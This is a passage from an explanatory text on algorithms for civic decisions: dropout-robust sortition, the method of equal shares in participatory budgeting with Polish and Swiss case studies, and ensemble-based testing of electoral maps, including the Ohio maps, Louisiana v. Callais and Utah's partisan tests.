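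The program also picks alternates without any randomness. Someone who works out which traits it favours could claim them and reach the panel by that route, which would undo much of the work on fair and robust lotteries. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, deal with this by drawing a slightly larger panel at the start and keeping every volunteer's chance between two limits, *α* and *β*. They treat the problem as a game. One side picks chances **p** within the limits, and an imagined opponent picks the most damaging pattern of dropouts δ that is consistent with rough estimates of the risks:

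min over **p**, max over δ, of the expected violation of the quotas.

The program alternates between the two sides, adjusting the chances slightly after each of the opponent's moves. The average of its choices approaches the best possible answer. The program then rounds these chances to an actual panel, which can cause further violations.

In simulations based on six Australian assemblies, the new method kept the panel's size after dropouts closer to the target than the method of Assos and colleagues did in five cases. For a target of 41, for example, the new method left 40.5 people on average and the older one 45.1. In the sixth case, the older method was almost exactly right and the new one fell about 4.5 people short of 51. Making chances of selection nearly equal increased the worst quota violation by 30 to 80 per cent of the quota's size, compared with setting no limits on the chances.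 These tests used a weaker opponent than the theory allows, because computing the strongest one was impractical.

### Traits nobody measured

Every algorithm here uses only the traits that organisers record. Suppose half the population distrusts the government but only one in ten volunteers does, and that these proportions are the same in every group with a quota. A panel of 40 will then have about four distrustful members instead of 20, whichever algorithm draws it. The panel can meet every quota and still be badly unrepresentative on the trait that matters most to its recommendations.

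De Azevedo and Gölz tested a milder version of this problem. They removed one trait's quotas at a time and checked how often the panel met them anyway. MaxEntropy met them more often than column generation, which draws from only a few panels. In many cases, none of those panels met the removed quotas. This is a good reason to draw from more panels, but a more random draw from a skewed pool still reproduces the skew, and distrustful people would still have about four seats.

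Organisers could ask volunteers whether they trust the government and add a quota based on the answers, but they would need to know the true share in the population and could not check whether volunteers were telling the truth. The quota would be most needed for groups that rarely volunteer, and the incentive to lie would also be strongest there, because each volunteer from such a group has the best odds of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues suggest discouraging manipulation by dropping quotas on strongly self-selected traits, but the panel could then be skewed on those traits again. Persuading more of the people who now ignore the invitation letter to take part would reduce both problems, but a selection algorithm cannot do that.

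## Dividing a city budget with the method of equal shares

*Participatory budgeting* gives all residents a vote on how to spend part of a city's money, whereas a citizens' assembly lets a few dozen people speak for everyone else. Residents propose projects such as a playground or a cycle path, officials check which ones are feasible, and residents vote on those. Porto Alegre in Brazil began doing this in 1989. According to a 2025 article from the University of Warsaw, 320 Polish municipalities were doing it by the end of 2022.

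Most cities fund the most popular projects first until the money runs out, a rule that Boehmer criticised for shutting out minorities. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes an invented city where residents vote only for projects in their own district. The most populous district's projects get the most votes, and the other three districts, with 280,000 people, get nothing. Real results can be lopsided too. In Warsaw in 2021, 39 per cent of voters directed 46 per cent of the money to cycling. Another 4.5 per cent wanted to renovate a school running track for 3.2 per cent of the money, but the city did not fund it.

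Many cities try to prevent this by giving each district its own budget and vote. But cyclists or parents scattered across the city then cannot combine their votes, and a park on a district boundary can get votes from only one side.

### The same ballots under two rules

Suppose ten residents have 100 euros to spend. Six of them approve a fountain, a mural and a bandstand, at 30 euros each. The other four approve only a football pitch, at 40 euros. The usual rule funds the first three projects, which leaves 10 euros, so the four who want the pitch get nothing, although they are 40 per cent of the voters.

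The *method of equal shares* gives each resident 10 euros of virtual money, which can go only to projects the resident approves. The six pay 5 euros each for the fountain and 5 each for the mural, which leaves them nothing for the bandstand. The four pay 10 euros each for the pitch. The city builds the fountain, the mural and the pitch for exactly 100 euros.

With a budget *b* and *n* voters, the method works like this:

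1. Give every voter *b*/*n*.
2. Set aside every project whose supporters no longer have enough money between them to pay for it.
3. Split the cost of each remaining project as evenly as possible among its supporters. Supporters who cannot afford an equal part pay all they have, and the others make up the difference. If *m*ᵢ is the money that supporter *i* has left, the highest payment ρ is the number for which Σᵢ min(*m*ᵢ, ρ) equals the cost.
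4. Fund the project with the lowest ρ, subtract the payments and return to step 2. Stop when no project remains.

In the example, ρ starts at 5 for the fountain, the mural and the bandstand, and at 10 for the pitch. Some cities let voters distribute points instead of ticking boxes. Payments are then proportional to points, so a voter who gives the mural four points pays twice as much for it as one who gives it two, if both have enough money.

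### Extended justified representation

The method rests on the idea that a tenth of the voters should control a tenth of the money. Peters and colleagues turned this into an axiom called *extended justified representation*. Let A(*i*) be the set of projects that voter *i* approves, and W the set that the city funds. A group of voters S has a claim to a set of projects T if every member of S approves every project in T and

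|S|/*n* ≥ cost(T)/*b*,

which means that the group's share of the budget would pay for T. The axiom requires that whenever S has a claim to T, at least one member *i* of S satisfies

|A(*i*) ∩ W| ≥ |T|.

The axiom requires at least one member of the group to approve at least as many funded projects as the group could have bought with its share of the budget. The four football fans could have bought the pitch, so the usual rule breaks the axiom when it funds nothing they approve. The other six could have bought two of their projects, and under equal shares each of them gets two.

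The guarantee covers only one member of a group because a guarantee for every member is impossible. Suppose six residents have 60 euros, and every project costs 20. Ida and Kay want a fountain, Ida and Jon a mural, and Jon and Kay a bandstand. The other three residents want three other projects in the same pattern. Each pair has a claim to the project it shares. Giving Ida, Jon and Kay at least one project each that they want takes two projects, and doing the same for the other three takes two more, but the budget covers only three. In large groups the guarantee protects more members, because it also applies to every subgroup that is big enough. If eight of ten voters had wanted the pitch, any four of them would have had a claim to it, so at most three could end up with nothing.

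Peters and colleagues proved that equal shares satisfies the axiom. For approval ballots, suppose T contains *t* projects, sorted from cheapest to most expensive. While a member of S has fewer than *j* funded projects, at least one of the *j* cheapest projects in T is still available, and the members of S could fund it by each paying at most the *j*-th project's cost divided by |S|. The method always picks the project with the lowest payment, so a member's *j*-th payment never exceeds that amount. The first *t* payments then add up to at most cost(T)/|S|, which is no more than the *b*/*n* each member started with. The members therefore cannot run out of money before one of them has *t* funded projects.

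Researchers could define proportionality this exactly because the definition uses only prices, a budget and ballots. Fairness also depends on things that ballots don't record and the axiom doesn't settle, such as whether a poor district deserves more than its share, or whether a playground for 50 children matters more than a dog run for 500 owners. The axiom assumes that every voter should have the same influence, and a city that disagrees should choose another rule.

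Proportionality can be defined exactly in several ways. The most natural definition, called the *core*, requires that no group be able to take its share of the budget and buy something that all its members prefer to the result. Sometimes no result satisfies it. Suppose Ida likes the fountain best, Jon the mural and Kay the bandstand. At least one of the two trios gets no more than one project from the 60-euro budget. Suppose it is theirs. If the city builds only the fountain for them, Jon and Kay would both rather spend their 20 euros on the bandstand. If it builds the bandstand, Ida and Jon prefer the mural, and if it builds the mural, Kay and Ida prefer the fountain. This is much like the majority cycle behind Arrow's theorem.

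Researchers are still working on proportionality axioms between the core and extended justified representation. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) compares several that differ only in how they measure what a group gets. If residents could test a published result against such an axiom, they could tell whether it is proportional without trusting the program that produced it. Checking every group of voters is infeasible in a city, since even 30 voters form more than a billion groups. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, extends a newer family of axioms, which a computer can check quickly, to ballots where voters assign points.

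### Choices that stay political

In 2019, residents of the 16th arrondissement of Paris voted to refurbish a sports facility for €560,000 and to buy materials for a school board game for €3,000. The sports facility got 775 votes and the board game 670. If each project counts as one unit of satisfaction, the board game was much better value for money. But many voters probably cared much more about the sports facility, and they couldn't show this by ticking projects on a ballot.

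The choice of measure can change which projects win. Suppose ten residents have 10 euros each. Eight of them approve a skate park that costs 60 euros, and five of those eight also approve an orchard that costs 35. If every project counts the same, the orchard is funded first, because it costs its supporters 7 euros each and the skate park costs 7.50. The skate park's supporters then have only 45 euros left, so it fails. If a project counts in proportion to its cost, the skate park is funded first because it has more votes. Its eight supporters pay 7.50 each, which leaves too little for the orchard. With the second measure, as with points, the guarantee is slightly weaker. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes it as holding "up to one project", meaning that some member of the group would reach the promised satisfaction if the city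 funded one more project.

A city must also decide what to do with leftover money. If the football pitch cost 45 euros instead of 40, its four supporters could not afford it, and the method would stop after the fountain and the mural with 40 euros unspent. If the city then spent the 40 euros on the most popular project that still fits, the bandstand would win and the majority would again get everything. The axiom permits this because the four no longer have a claim to the pitch.

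Wieliczka, Aarau and Świecie, the first places to use the method, raised everyone's virtual amount step by step and repeated the calculation, stopping before the selected projects would cost more than the real budget. In Wieliczka, the amount could rise from about 151 złoty per voter to 313 because many voters' virtual money went unspent. Raising the amounts would not help in the example, because the fountain, the mural and the pitch together cost 105 euros. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) argues that strict proportionality can waste money in this way, and proposes letting supporters exceed their shares within limits.

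### Wieliczka, Aarau and Świecie

Wieliczka in southern Poland first used the method in April 2023, to spend a million złoty on environmental projects. The Swiss city of Aarau followed in June with 50,000 francs, and the Polish municipality of Świecie in September with 1.07 million złoty. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, compare the results with what the usual rule would have funded:

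| Place | Voters | Projects on the ballot | Funded by equal shares | Usual rule would have funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka | 6,586 | 64 | 30 | 23 |
| Aarau | 1,703 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie | 2,553 | 22 | 17 | 9 |

The share of voters who get a project they voted for is a better measure of the result than the number of projects, since a city can fund many cheap projects that few people want. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) report in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* that 18 per cent of voters in Wieliczka got none of the projects they had voted for, while the usual rule would have left 28 per cent with none, so about 660 more people got something. The usual rule would also have left the south of the municipality without any project. In Aarau, it would have funded only city-wide projects and projects in the central district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee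 2023*.

People who developed or promoted the method made most of these comparisons, which assume that residents would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under the old rule. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but the assumption is doubtful because Aarau told residents in advance that cheap projects would need fewer votes, which probably encouraged cheap proposals.

Popular projects can also lose under equal shares. In Aarau, the third most popular project, a "wild bees' paradise" that a third of voters supported, lost because it would have taken 40 per cent of the budget. Average satisfaction can fall too. In the example of the fountain and the football pitch, the average voter gets 1.8 approved projects under the usual rule and 1.6 under equal shares. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) found that equal shares spread satisfaction more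 evenly in that city's data but lowered the average. In Wieliczka, equal shares raised the average from 1.47 projects to 1.61.

Half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, so if it lost, their virtual money could not fund another. Świecie therefore required everyone to choose at least three, according to *Świecie 2023*. It also excluded any project whose share of the votes was less than a third of its share of the budget. This rule excluded one project, which received votes from 14.7 per cent of voters but cost 48.2 per cent of the budget.

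Few people voted in either place. Świecie's voters made up about 8 per cent of its population. Aarau hoped for 5,000 voters and got about 1,700. Of these, 1,330 lived in the city, making up 6 per cent of its residents. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had 1,800 people vote in four experimental elections. They found that equal shares gave much the same result even without most of their votes, while the usual rule's results changed a lot. This is reassuring about small samples, but not about a real election in which the people who stay at home want different things from those who vote.

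By the end of 2024, Aarau's residents had carried out only nine of the 17 winning projects, according to *Stadtidee*, the city's own evaluation (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025). Another five had more time to finish, and three had failed, including a set of public bicycle pumps that the city now planned to install itself. The city had spent about 29,000 francs on projects and 59,000 on outside help, publicity and events, though a first trial is bound to cost more than a routine vote.

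Other places have since adopted the method, including Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands. Pruszków county (Powiat Pruszkowski) in Poland set out the method in an annex to its regulations, *Opis sposobu wyboru projektów do realizacji w ramach Budżetu Inicjatyw Społecznych*. It sets each voter's initial amount at "not less than" the budget divided by the number of voters, which allows the amount to be raised if money is left over. By April 2025 the city of Pruszków had decided to use the method for its entire participatory budget of about 2.2 million złoty, which no Polish city had done before.

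*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a version of the method for a smaller group. In the 2025 Kultur Komitee, 38 residents assessed 121 proposals and divided 378,901 francs among 43 of them. The residents had equal budgets as individuals, and further budgets as members of groups that each judged one kind of impact.

### Leaving a popular project off the ballot

The University of Warsaw's article calls equal shares resistant to manipulation, which is partly true of manipulation by people who propose projects. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* that the usual rule gives proposers a reason to bundle projects and inflate costs, because cost hardly affects the result. Under equal shares, a more expensive project needs more of its supporters' shares of the budget.

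But voters can still gain by lying. Suppose ten residents split a budget of 100 euros equally. All ten approve a park for 45 euros, seven approve a playground for 38, and the other three, including Dana, approve chess tables for 18. If everyone votes honestly, each pays 4.50 for the park and has 5.50 left. The seven then fund the playground at about 5.43 each. The three chess players have a total of 16.50, which is not enough for the tables, and the 17 euros left in the overall budget wouldn't cover them either.

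Now suppose Dana doesn't vote for the park. The other nine pay 5 euros each for it and have 5 euros each left. The seven playground supporters then have only 35 euros, so they can't afford the playground. The chess players have 20 euros because Dana still has all 10, so they buy their tables. Dana gets both the park and the tables without paying for the park.

Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that no proportional rule can prevent this. The theorem, first published in 2018, concerns the choice of a committee with *k* seats, which is the same problem as a budget in which every project costs the same. For three or more seats, no rule that always names one winning committee satisfies all of these conditions:

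- Proportionality: if at least *n*/*k* voters approve only candidate *c*, and nobody else approves *c*, then *c* wins a seat.
- Strategyproofness: voters cannot keep all the winners they approve and gain another by dropping approved candidates from their ballots.
- Weak efficiency: a candidate whom nobody approves does not win a seat.

Simply electing the *k* candidates with the most approvals is strategyproof but not proportional. Equal shares is proportional, so it cannot be strategyproof.

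Peters found the core of the proof by computer. A program translated the conditions for a small election into a logic puzzle and showed that the puzzle had no solution. Peters then extended the result to larger elections by hand. Three readers later found a gap in the proof of one lemma, and Peters had to add the efficiency condition to close it. Checking the full proof by machine would have exposed the gap at once.

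A weaker protection against lying may be possible. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, found the same conflict when voters approve whole parties. They then required only that voters who would otherwise get no representation cannot gain by lying. Most common rules fail even this requirement, but a rule that gives as many voters as possible at least one representative meets it.

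The theorem does not show how often voters have such an opportunity, or take it. We can't tell from ballots alone, because a resident who leaves out the park may simply dislike parks. Most of the 3,328 people in Wieliczka who chose a single project probably came to support a friend's or neighbour's proposal, though they could have been voting strategically. When Yang and colleagues asked students what had guided their choices in a hypothetical vote, the students rated a project's chance of winning as the least important factor, at an average of 1.99 out of 5, but they had nothing at stake.

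A close result in Wieliczka shows why the trick is hard to plan. A "green lesson" project cost 50,000 złoty, and its supporters had 49,998 left. A supporter who left a more popular project off the ballot to free up the missing 2 złoty would probably still not have got the "green lesson" funded, because the city had only 4,921 złoty left in its real budget. Adding the project would have exceeded that budget, so the program would have gone back to a smaller amount per voter, which would probably have left the project short again.

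Free-riding can also backfire if too many people try it. If six of the ten residents left the park off their ballots, the other four would have only 40 euros for it, and everyone might lose the park. Świecie's rule that voters must choose at least three projects makes free-riding slightly harder, though voters can fill the extra places with projects that have no chance of winning. The risk seems tolerable for budgets of this size, but it would be more serious if organised groups could coordinate their ballots over much larger sums.

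### What voters make of the method

Yang and colleagues found that 180 students in Zurich rated the result from equal shares as fairer than the result from the usual rule, though residents might be expected to distrust a method so hard to carry out by hand. The students saw both results for an invented vote on 24 projects, labelled only Method A and Method B. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fairness of the result from equal shares at 3.61 and that of the usual rule at 2.99.

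The students then received one of three explanations: how each method works, how satisfied the voters were, or how the money was spread across districts and types of project. Afterwards, the average fairness rating for equal shares rose to 3.93, while the usual rule stayed at 2.97. Among those who learned how the methods work, only 49 per cent said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87 per cent for the usual rule. They still trusted equal shares more after the explanation than before, but the wording of the trust question had changed in between. Students are not typical residents, and people may say they understand a method without being able to apply it.

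In surveys in Aarau, Pournaras and colleagues found that 54 per cent of respondents preferred equal shares before the vote and 80 per cent after it. The share who considered it the fairer rule rose from 45 to 89 per cent. Most of the change came from seeing the results under both rules, and explaining the method added only about 5 percentage points. Even supporters of the wild bees' paradise, which lost under equal shares, tended to prefer that method.

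But only 53 per cent understood how the method calculates the winners, and only 41 per cent thought it fair that popular projects have a harder time getting money. Many people therefore liked the overall result but did not like one of its main consequences. The city's own report describes milder support for using the method again, averaging 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, and says the method was hard to explain.

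Wieliczka's way of explaining the result may help residents understand it more than a lesson on the algorithm would. Flis and colleagues explained why particular projects had lost. For example, supporters of a 100,000-złoty nature trail had spent 62,700 złoty of their virtual money on more popular projects, and the 93,900 they had left was too little to fund the trail. Anyone can follow that arithmetic, much as Boehmer proposed. To confirm the amounts, though, a resident has to rely on someone who can work through the technical report published with the result.

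## Algorithms that draw and judge electoral districts

Cities that give each district its own participatory budget have to draw district boundaries, and so does any country that elects its legislature by district. In most US states, the state legislature draws the districts for Congress, so politicians can choose which voters share a district. *Gerrymandering* means drawing boundaries to favour a party or group. Mapmakers *pack* some opposing voters into a few districts, which those voters win by huge margins. They *crack* the rest, spreading them so thinly across the other districts that they lose there.

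A lopsided election result can arise without partisan intent. If a party's supporters are concentrated in a few cities, even an impartial mapmaker may pack them into a few districts. Researchers therefore have a computer draw thousands of lawful maps without regard to party, called an *ensemble*, and apply the same votes to each. If the enacted map favours a party more than almost every map in the ensemble, the state's geography and the rules built into the program are unlikely to explain the result.

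### Ten maps of a nine-square state

Suppose a state consists of nine squares with equal populations:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The three-by-three grid needs three districts of three squares each, and the squares in a district must connect along their sides. Exactly ten plans do this. A party wins a district by carrying at least two of its squares. The table shows how many seats the Greens win if they carry only the four corners (1, 3, 7 and 9) or only the top row (1, 2 and 3). In each case, the Oranges carry the other squares.

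| Plan | Districts | Green seats, corners | Green seats, top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 123, 456, 789 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 147, 258, 369 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 123, 457, 689 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 123, 478, 569 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 124, 356, 789 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 145, 236, 789 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 147, 235, 689 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 147, 236, 589 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 124, 578, 369 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 125, 478, 369 | 1 | 1 |

If the Greens hold the four corners, a minority of the nine squares, plans A and B give them two of the three seats, and the other eight plans don't. If they hold the top row instead, only plan B gives them no seats, so an Orange legislature that chose it would look suspicious. An outcome found in only one of ten plans is weak evidence, but a real ensemble has thousands of plans and can provide much stronger evidence.

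If the Greens carried squares 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead of the corners, their total vote would be the same, but all ten plans would give them one seat. An ensemble therefore shows how many seats a party tends to win given a state's geography, which may differ from its proportional share.

### Sampling the maps of a real state

Ohio has nearly 9,000 precincts, the small areas that organise voting, and elects 15 members of Congress. No computer could list every way of grouping the precincts into 15 districts, so a program has to draw a sample. Its designers must first decide how probable each plan should be. They give every plan ξ a score J(ξ), which rises with faults such as split counties, and aim for the probabilities

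π(ξ) ∝ exp(−J(ξ)).

A plan that scores 2 points lower than another is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely to enter the sample, and a plan with an infinite score is never sampled. *The Marked Edge Walk* (McWhorter and DeFord, 2025) explains that making all connected plans equally likely gives a poor baseline, because most such plans have highly contorted districts.

Most programs treat the state as a network in which links join neighbouring precincts. A *spanning tree* is a set of links that connects every precinct in a region without forming a loop, so cutting any one link divides the region into two connected parts. *Recombination*, or ReCom, merges two neighbouring districts, draws a random spanning tree through the merged region, and cuts a link that leaves equal populations on both sides, repeating this many thousands of times. Suppose the program starts from plan A in the nine-square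 state and merges the top two rows. Those six squares have 15 spanning trees, of which nine have a link that separates three squares from the other three. Three of the nine lead back to plan A, three to plan E and three to plan F, so the three plans are equally likely.

Over a long run, however, ReCom does not visit all plans equally often. *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (DeFord, Herschlag and Mattingly, 2025) notes that nobody knows its distribution in general and that different versions have different ones. The distribution can be calculated for the nine-square state, where the baseline depends on how the program chooses which districts to merge, a detail few judges would think to ask about. If the program gives every pair of neighbouring districts the same chance of merging, it spends 1/14 of its time on each of plans A and B, and 3/28 on each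 of the others. Maps that give the corner Greens two seats then make up a seventh of the sample. If the program instead picks a random border between two squares and merges the districts on either side, all ten plans are equally likely and the share is a fifth.

The *Metropolis–Hastings* method corrects for this. If Q(ξ, ξ′) is the chance that the program proposes a move from plan ξ to plan ξ′, it accepts the move with probability

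min(1, π(ξ′)Q(ξ′, ξ) / π(ξ)Q(ξ, ξ′)).

The first version of ReCom proposes E from A with probability 1/6, but A from E with probability only 1/9. To make the plans equally likely, the program should accept the move from A to E two times out of three. On a real map, calculating the probability that ReCom would propose the reverse move would take far too long. Programs that keep track of a spanning tree for each district, as well as the districts themselves, can calculate it.

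The *Cycle Walk* does this and makes smaller changes than ReCom. One kind of move adds a link to a district's tree, which creates a loop, and then removes a different link from that loop. This changes the tree but not the district. A larger move joins two neighbouring districts' trees in a loop and cuts the loop to leave two balanced trees, which transfers some precincts between the districts. The Metropolis–Hastings correction lets the designers choose the distribution that the algorithm samples from.

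*Sequential Monte Carlo* builds its maps from scratch. As O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan (2026), in *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation*, describe it, the program starts with many blank maps and splits each into regions step by step. After every step it weights the partial maps, so that the next step copies more often those that the target distribution favours. The target is

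π(ξ) ∝ exp(−J(ξ)) · ∏ₖ τ(Gₖ)ᵖ,

where τ(Gₖ) is the number of spanning trees in district *k*. Compact districts have more of them, so a larger exponent *p* favours compact maps. O'Sullivan and colleagues call *p* = 1 a convenient default for computation but stress that it has "no normative significance". They recommend that researchers check the compactness of the sampled maps with other measures when choosing *p*.

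The exponent greatly affects how likely each map is to be drawn. McWhorter and DeFord found that weighting plans by their number of spanning trees makes a map they had sampled about 10⁴⁶⁶ times as likely as Texas's enacted congressional map. Lawmakers may well want compact districts, but none of them voted for a preference that strong.

### Has the program run long enough?

Recombination and the Cycle Walk change one map a little at a time, so their early samples resemble the starting map. McWhorter and DeFord tested how long a similar program takes to find every balanced two-district plan for Cheshire County, New Hampshire, which has 27 small areas and 34,225 such plans. The program found 99 per cent of them after a million steps and all of them after ten million. The plans it found last tended to be the least compact, so stopping early would have biased the sample.

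This check required a complete list of maps, which nobody has for a state like Ohio. Researchers instead run several chains of maps independently and calculate a statistic called R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. Disagreement shows that the chains have not run long enough, but chains that have not run long enough can still agree if they have all missed the same maps. Sequential Monte Carlo has a related weakness. Its guarantee holds only as the number of maps grows without limit, and after many rounds of copying, most of the finished maps may descend from a few early ones.

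### Ohio's three maps

Ohio is a hard case for these programs because its constitution has strict rules about counties and cities. A 2018 amendment also forbids a plan that "unduly favors or disfavors" a party if the legislature adopts it without support from both parties. The state's supreme court struck down the 2021 map on this ground, and then struck down its 2022 replacement. Ohio still used the replacement in 2022 and 2024. The US Supreme Court later set aside the second ruling, and the case ended. In October 2025 a commission unanimously adopted a third map.

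*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) compared all three with ensembles drawn by the Cycle Walk. Every sampled plan had 15 connected districts with populations within 2 per cent of equal, and kept at least 65 of the 88 counties whole. No county could lie in more than two districts, and two districts could share parts of more than one county only if the counties were very large. The team also kept Akron, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Dayton and Toledo undivided.

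The commission had never stated its other criteria, so the team inferred them from the official maps. For every city and village *m*, they counted the residents who fall outside the district that holds most of it:

Σₘ (*p*ₘ − max over *d* of *p*ₘ,ᵈ),

where *p*ₘ is the population of *m* and *p*ₘ,ᵈ the part of it in district *d*. A city of 100,000 with 70,000 people in one district and 30,000 in another adds 30,000 to the total. The team adjusted the scores until the sampled plans resembled the official ones on this measure and on compactness. They built four ensembles of 20,000 plans each: one with minimal criteria, one tuned to the 2025 map, one tuned to the two earlier maps, and one that protects towns more strictly than any official map.

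An older sampling method failed because its chains still gave different results after long runs. With the Cycle Walk, four independent chains gave closely matching results, and R̂ was at most 1.007 for the ensemble tuned to the 2025 map. The team then applied the votes from 31 statewide elections between 2016 and 2026 to every plan. In the 2018 election for governor, for example, Democrats received 47.9 per cent of the two-party vote. Those votes would give them five to eight seats in a typical sampled plan, most often seven.

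| | 2021 map | 2022 map | 2025 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats with the 2018 votes for governor | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Sampled plans less symmetric than this map | 383 (1.9%) | 16 (0.08%) | 4 (0.02%) |

A map is symmetric if either party would win the same number of seats with a given share of the vote. To test this, the team shifted the votes in every district by an equal amount until the Democrats had, say, 52 per cent of the statewide vote, counted the seats they would win, and then did the same for the Republicans.

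The official maps also show how the Democrats lost seats. The two most Democratic districts are more Democratic than their counterparts in 90 to 95 per cent of sampled plans, which suggests packing. The next three districts, where Democrats might otherwise win, have unusually many Republican voters. On the 2025 map, these three hold a larger share of the state's Republican voters than their counterparts in 99 per cent of sampled plans. This is true for every election before 2026.

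In November 2026 the same map elected eight Democrats and seven Republicans. Democrats had an exceptionally good year and won 54.2 per cent of the two-party vote for governor. Applied to the 2025 map, those votes would give them ten seats, one more than the most common sampled outcome, because Republicans had spread their voters too thinly to hold their seats against a swing of that size. Herschlag and colleagues still call the map a Republican gerrymander, persuasively, because a map can favour a party at the vote margins its designers expected but not at others. Representatives of both parties had voted for the map, so agreement between parties evidently doesn't prove that a map is fair either.

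Members of the public had submitted 104 maps. About four fifths obeyed the county rules, but only 24 were as compact as the ensemble. One map would have given Republicans all 15 seats under the 2020 presidential vote and Democrats all 15 under the 2026 vote for governor. The median public map still came close to the ensemble in most districts, which gives the baseline some independent support.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall finding. Even with 5,000 plans per chain, the two chains that agreed least differed on about 8 per cent of their plans when the team compared Democratic vote shares, so "4 in 20,000" could easily be several times higher. The 2026 votes are partly estimates. The team may also have missed a legitimate aim, such as keeping incumbents out of each other's districts. But the official maps stood out in all three ensembles the team tested against election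 results, including the one with the strictest protection for towns, so a different preference about towns would not explain them.

### What *Louisiana v. Callais* did to the baseline

Ohio's constitution gives researchers a list of rules, but federal law has no agreed axiom for a fair map comparable to proportionality in a city budget, so courts have to settle the value specification as they decide cases. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Claims about race remained possible under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protects minority voters' opportunity to elect representatives of their choice. Challengers typically submitted an *illustrative map* with an additional compact district in which the minority group formed a majority.

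Louisiana's population is about one third Black, but one of the six districts in its 2022 map had a Black majority. After a federal judge found that the law probably required a second, the legislature drew a new map in which the added district stretched about 250 miles, and other voters sued. On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new map by six votes to three in *Louisiana v. Callais*. The Court also set two new conditions for the illustrative maps that challengers submit. Challengers may not use race as a criterion in drawing them, and the maps must meet all the state's legitimate aims as well as the state's own map does, including political aims such as a target number of seats for a party or a safe margin for an incumbent. Challengers must also show that racial differences in voting are not simply differences between parties.

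Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, described a map as the output of an algorithm whose parameters the state chooses. Equal population is required, but the state may add other parameters, including one to "promote the prospects of a particular political party". Minority voters, like all voters, are entitled to whatever opportunity results from these parameters, "nothing less and nothing more". Alito left room for a claim based on an ensemble of maps. If the state's own algorithm yields many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, a court may infer racial discrimination.

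The nine-square state shows what the political parameter does. Suppose the top row is Black, the other squares are white, and Black voters support the Greens while white voters support the Oranges. Nine of the ten plans then have a majority-Black district, and plan B, which has none, is the outlier. If the legislature declares that it wants the Oranges to win all three seats, J in the notation of the sampling programs becomes infinite for every plan with a Green seat. Only plan B remains, so the former outlier is now the entire baseline, and no illustrative map can meet the legislature's aim.

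Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gives a similar example. A circular county in the middle of a state is 90 per cent Black, and the legislature splits it among six white districts. The old law would have forbidden this. Kagan wrote that, after the ruling, the state can say it wants six Republican seats. Where party support follows race, no map with a majority-Black district can produce that result, so states have "an automatic political-gerrymandering defense".

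The majority answered that without its rule, litigants could present a partisan complaint as a racial one, and that computers now let challengers easily find a suitable map if one exists. The first concern is a real problem, since the same boundary can serve both motives. The second argument does not answer Kagan's objection, because no suitable map exists in her example or in the nine-square state.

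Ensembles can still separate race from party where the two overlap less. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (McWhorter, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new Texas map that Republicans defended as purely partisan. The mathematician Moon Duchin generated maps with a similar Republican advantage and found that the enacted map was a racial outlier even among them. But the Supreme Court counted the lack of a specific alternative map heavily against the challengers. Two weeks after *Callais*, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) noted that some states had already changed their maps to eliminate majority-minority districts.

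### Utah writes its own test

Utah's voters approved Proposition 4 in 2018. It forbids maps that unduly favour a party and requires mapmakers to use the best available scientific methods, including measures of partisan symmetry. A court ordered a new congressional map in 2025, and on 6 October legislators approved one. In the same session, they passed a bill specifying which tests to use for judging maps (KPCW, 2025). Its sponsor, Senator Brady Brammer, told legislators that it provided "objective measures" of whether a map was unduly partisan (Deseret News, 2025).

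The Utah Senate's *Proposed Redistricting Standards Bill Now Include Three Tests* lists the thresholds. In a state with four seats, a map passes the *partisan bias test* if each party would win two seats in a tied election. The *mean-median test* allows a difference of at most 2 percentage points between a party's mean and median vote share across the districts. The third test compares the map with an ensemble of alternative maps.

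The tests work very differently in a state where one party dominates. Suppose that Democrats receive 39 per cent of the vote and that all four districts have the same turnout. To simulate a tie, the partisan bias test adds 11 points to the Democratic share everywhere:

| | One Democratic district | No Democratic district |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share by district | 57, 33, 33, 33 | 41, 40, 38, 37 |
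| Seats Democrats actually win | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Shares in the imagined tie | 68, 44, 44, 44 | 52, 51, 49, 48 |
| Democratic seats in the tie | 1, so it fails | 2, so it passes |
| Mean minus median | 6 points, so it fails | 0 points, so it passes |

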